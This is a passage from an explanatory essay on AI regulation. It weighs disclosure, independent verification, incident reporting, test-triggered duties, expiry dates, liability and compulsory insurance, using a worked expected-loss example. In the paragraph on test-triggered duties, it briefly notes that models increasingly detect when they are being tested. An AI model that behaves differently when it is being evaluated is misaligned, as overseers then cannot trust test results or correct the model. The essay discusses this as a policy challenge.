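| Incident reporting | Little | Little, though they may never hear of an incident | No |
| Duties triggered by tests | Somewhat, because tests cost money | Heavily, if the duty requires control after release | Partly |
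| Expiry dates | Less than a permanent rule | For less time than a permanent rule | Less than a permanent rule |
| Liability | Somewhat, because they can afford lawsuits | Heavily, if it covers modified copies | Little |
| Compulsory insurance | Possibly a lot | Heavily, because they have little income | Yes, through the price |

Disclosure does best, but it cannot stop a company that openly reports a danger and carries on. It can still change behaviour. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use the documents in court. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that requiring companies to keep such records would remove the temptation to leave dangers undocumented, and that companies would take more care if courts and the public could examine the records.

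Someone also has to check what companies disclose. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that California will soon begin to designate and oversee independent organisations that verify AI risks. They are sceptical of relying on an industry body like the one Demis Hassabis proposed. His model, the stockbrokers' body, enforces laws passed by Congress under the supervision of a federal agency. An AI body without such laws or supervision would have much less authority.

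Regulators can require incident reporting without predicting which harm will come first. The California report adds that existing agencies could often act on incident reports without new powers. But developers can only report incidents they notice. If the reporting deadline had started when OpenAI discovered the July attack, the report would have come too late to help. Incident reporting therefore works best when developers must also monitor for incidents.

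Tying duties to test results addresses more of the complaint that regulation is based on speculation. For instance, a law could require a developer to tighten its security once a model can take over a simulated company network. If no model ever can, the developer pays only for the tests. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree in advance on the response, and officials can act on a warning without waiting for a new law. Choosing a good test is difficult, especially as models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

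An expiry date makes a mistaken rule easier to get rid of, which reduces the option value of waiting. If a rule costs 1 a year in lost competition, a two-year limit caps the loss at 2 unless legislators renew it. But a rule might expire just as the danger arrives, and companies that benefit from it can lobby for its renewal. Some companies may also put off expensive safety work if they expect the rule to lapse. Expiry dates suit deregulation too. The draft bill of June 2026, for example, would have pre-empted state laws for only three years.

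Liability largely avoids forecasts because a court can examine harm that has already happened, which is why Dickinson prefers it. It works badly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion takes a 1% risk of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It would refuse to spend $200 million on a precaution that removed the whole risk, even though the precaution would save society an expected $1 billion.

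Compulsory insurance could reduce this gap. Trout argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that insurers can inspect companies, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. He acknowledges that insurance can also make companies less careful, and that insurers sometimes settle for superficial compliance checks.

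Trout recommends requiring developers to insure only against catastrophic risks, not routine accidents. A specialised insurer would cover the few major developers, which could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Ideally, he would make the insurer a mutual, which belongs to its customers. Members would then have a reason to watch each other, since one company's disaster would cost them all. But a new developer might have to buy this compulsory insurance from a company that its largest rivals own.
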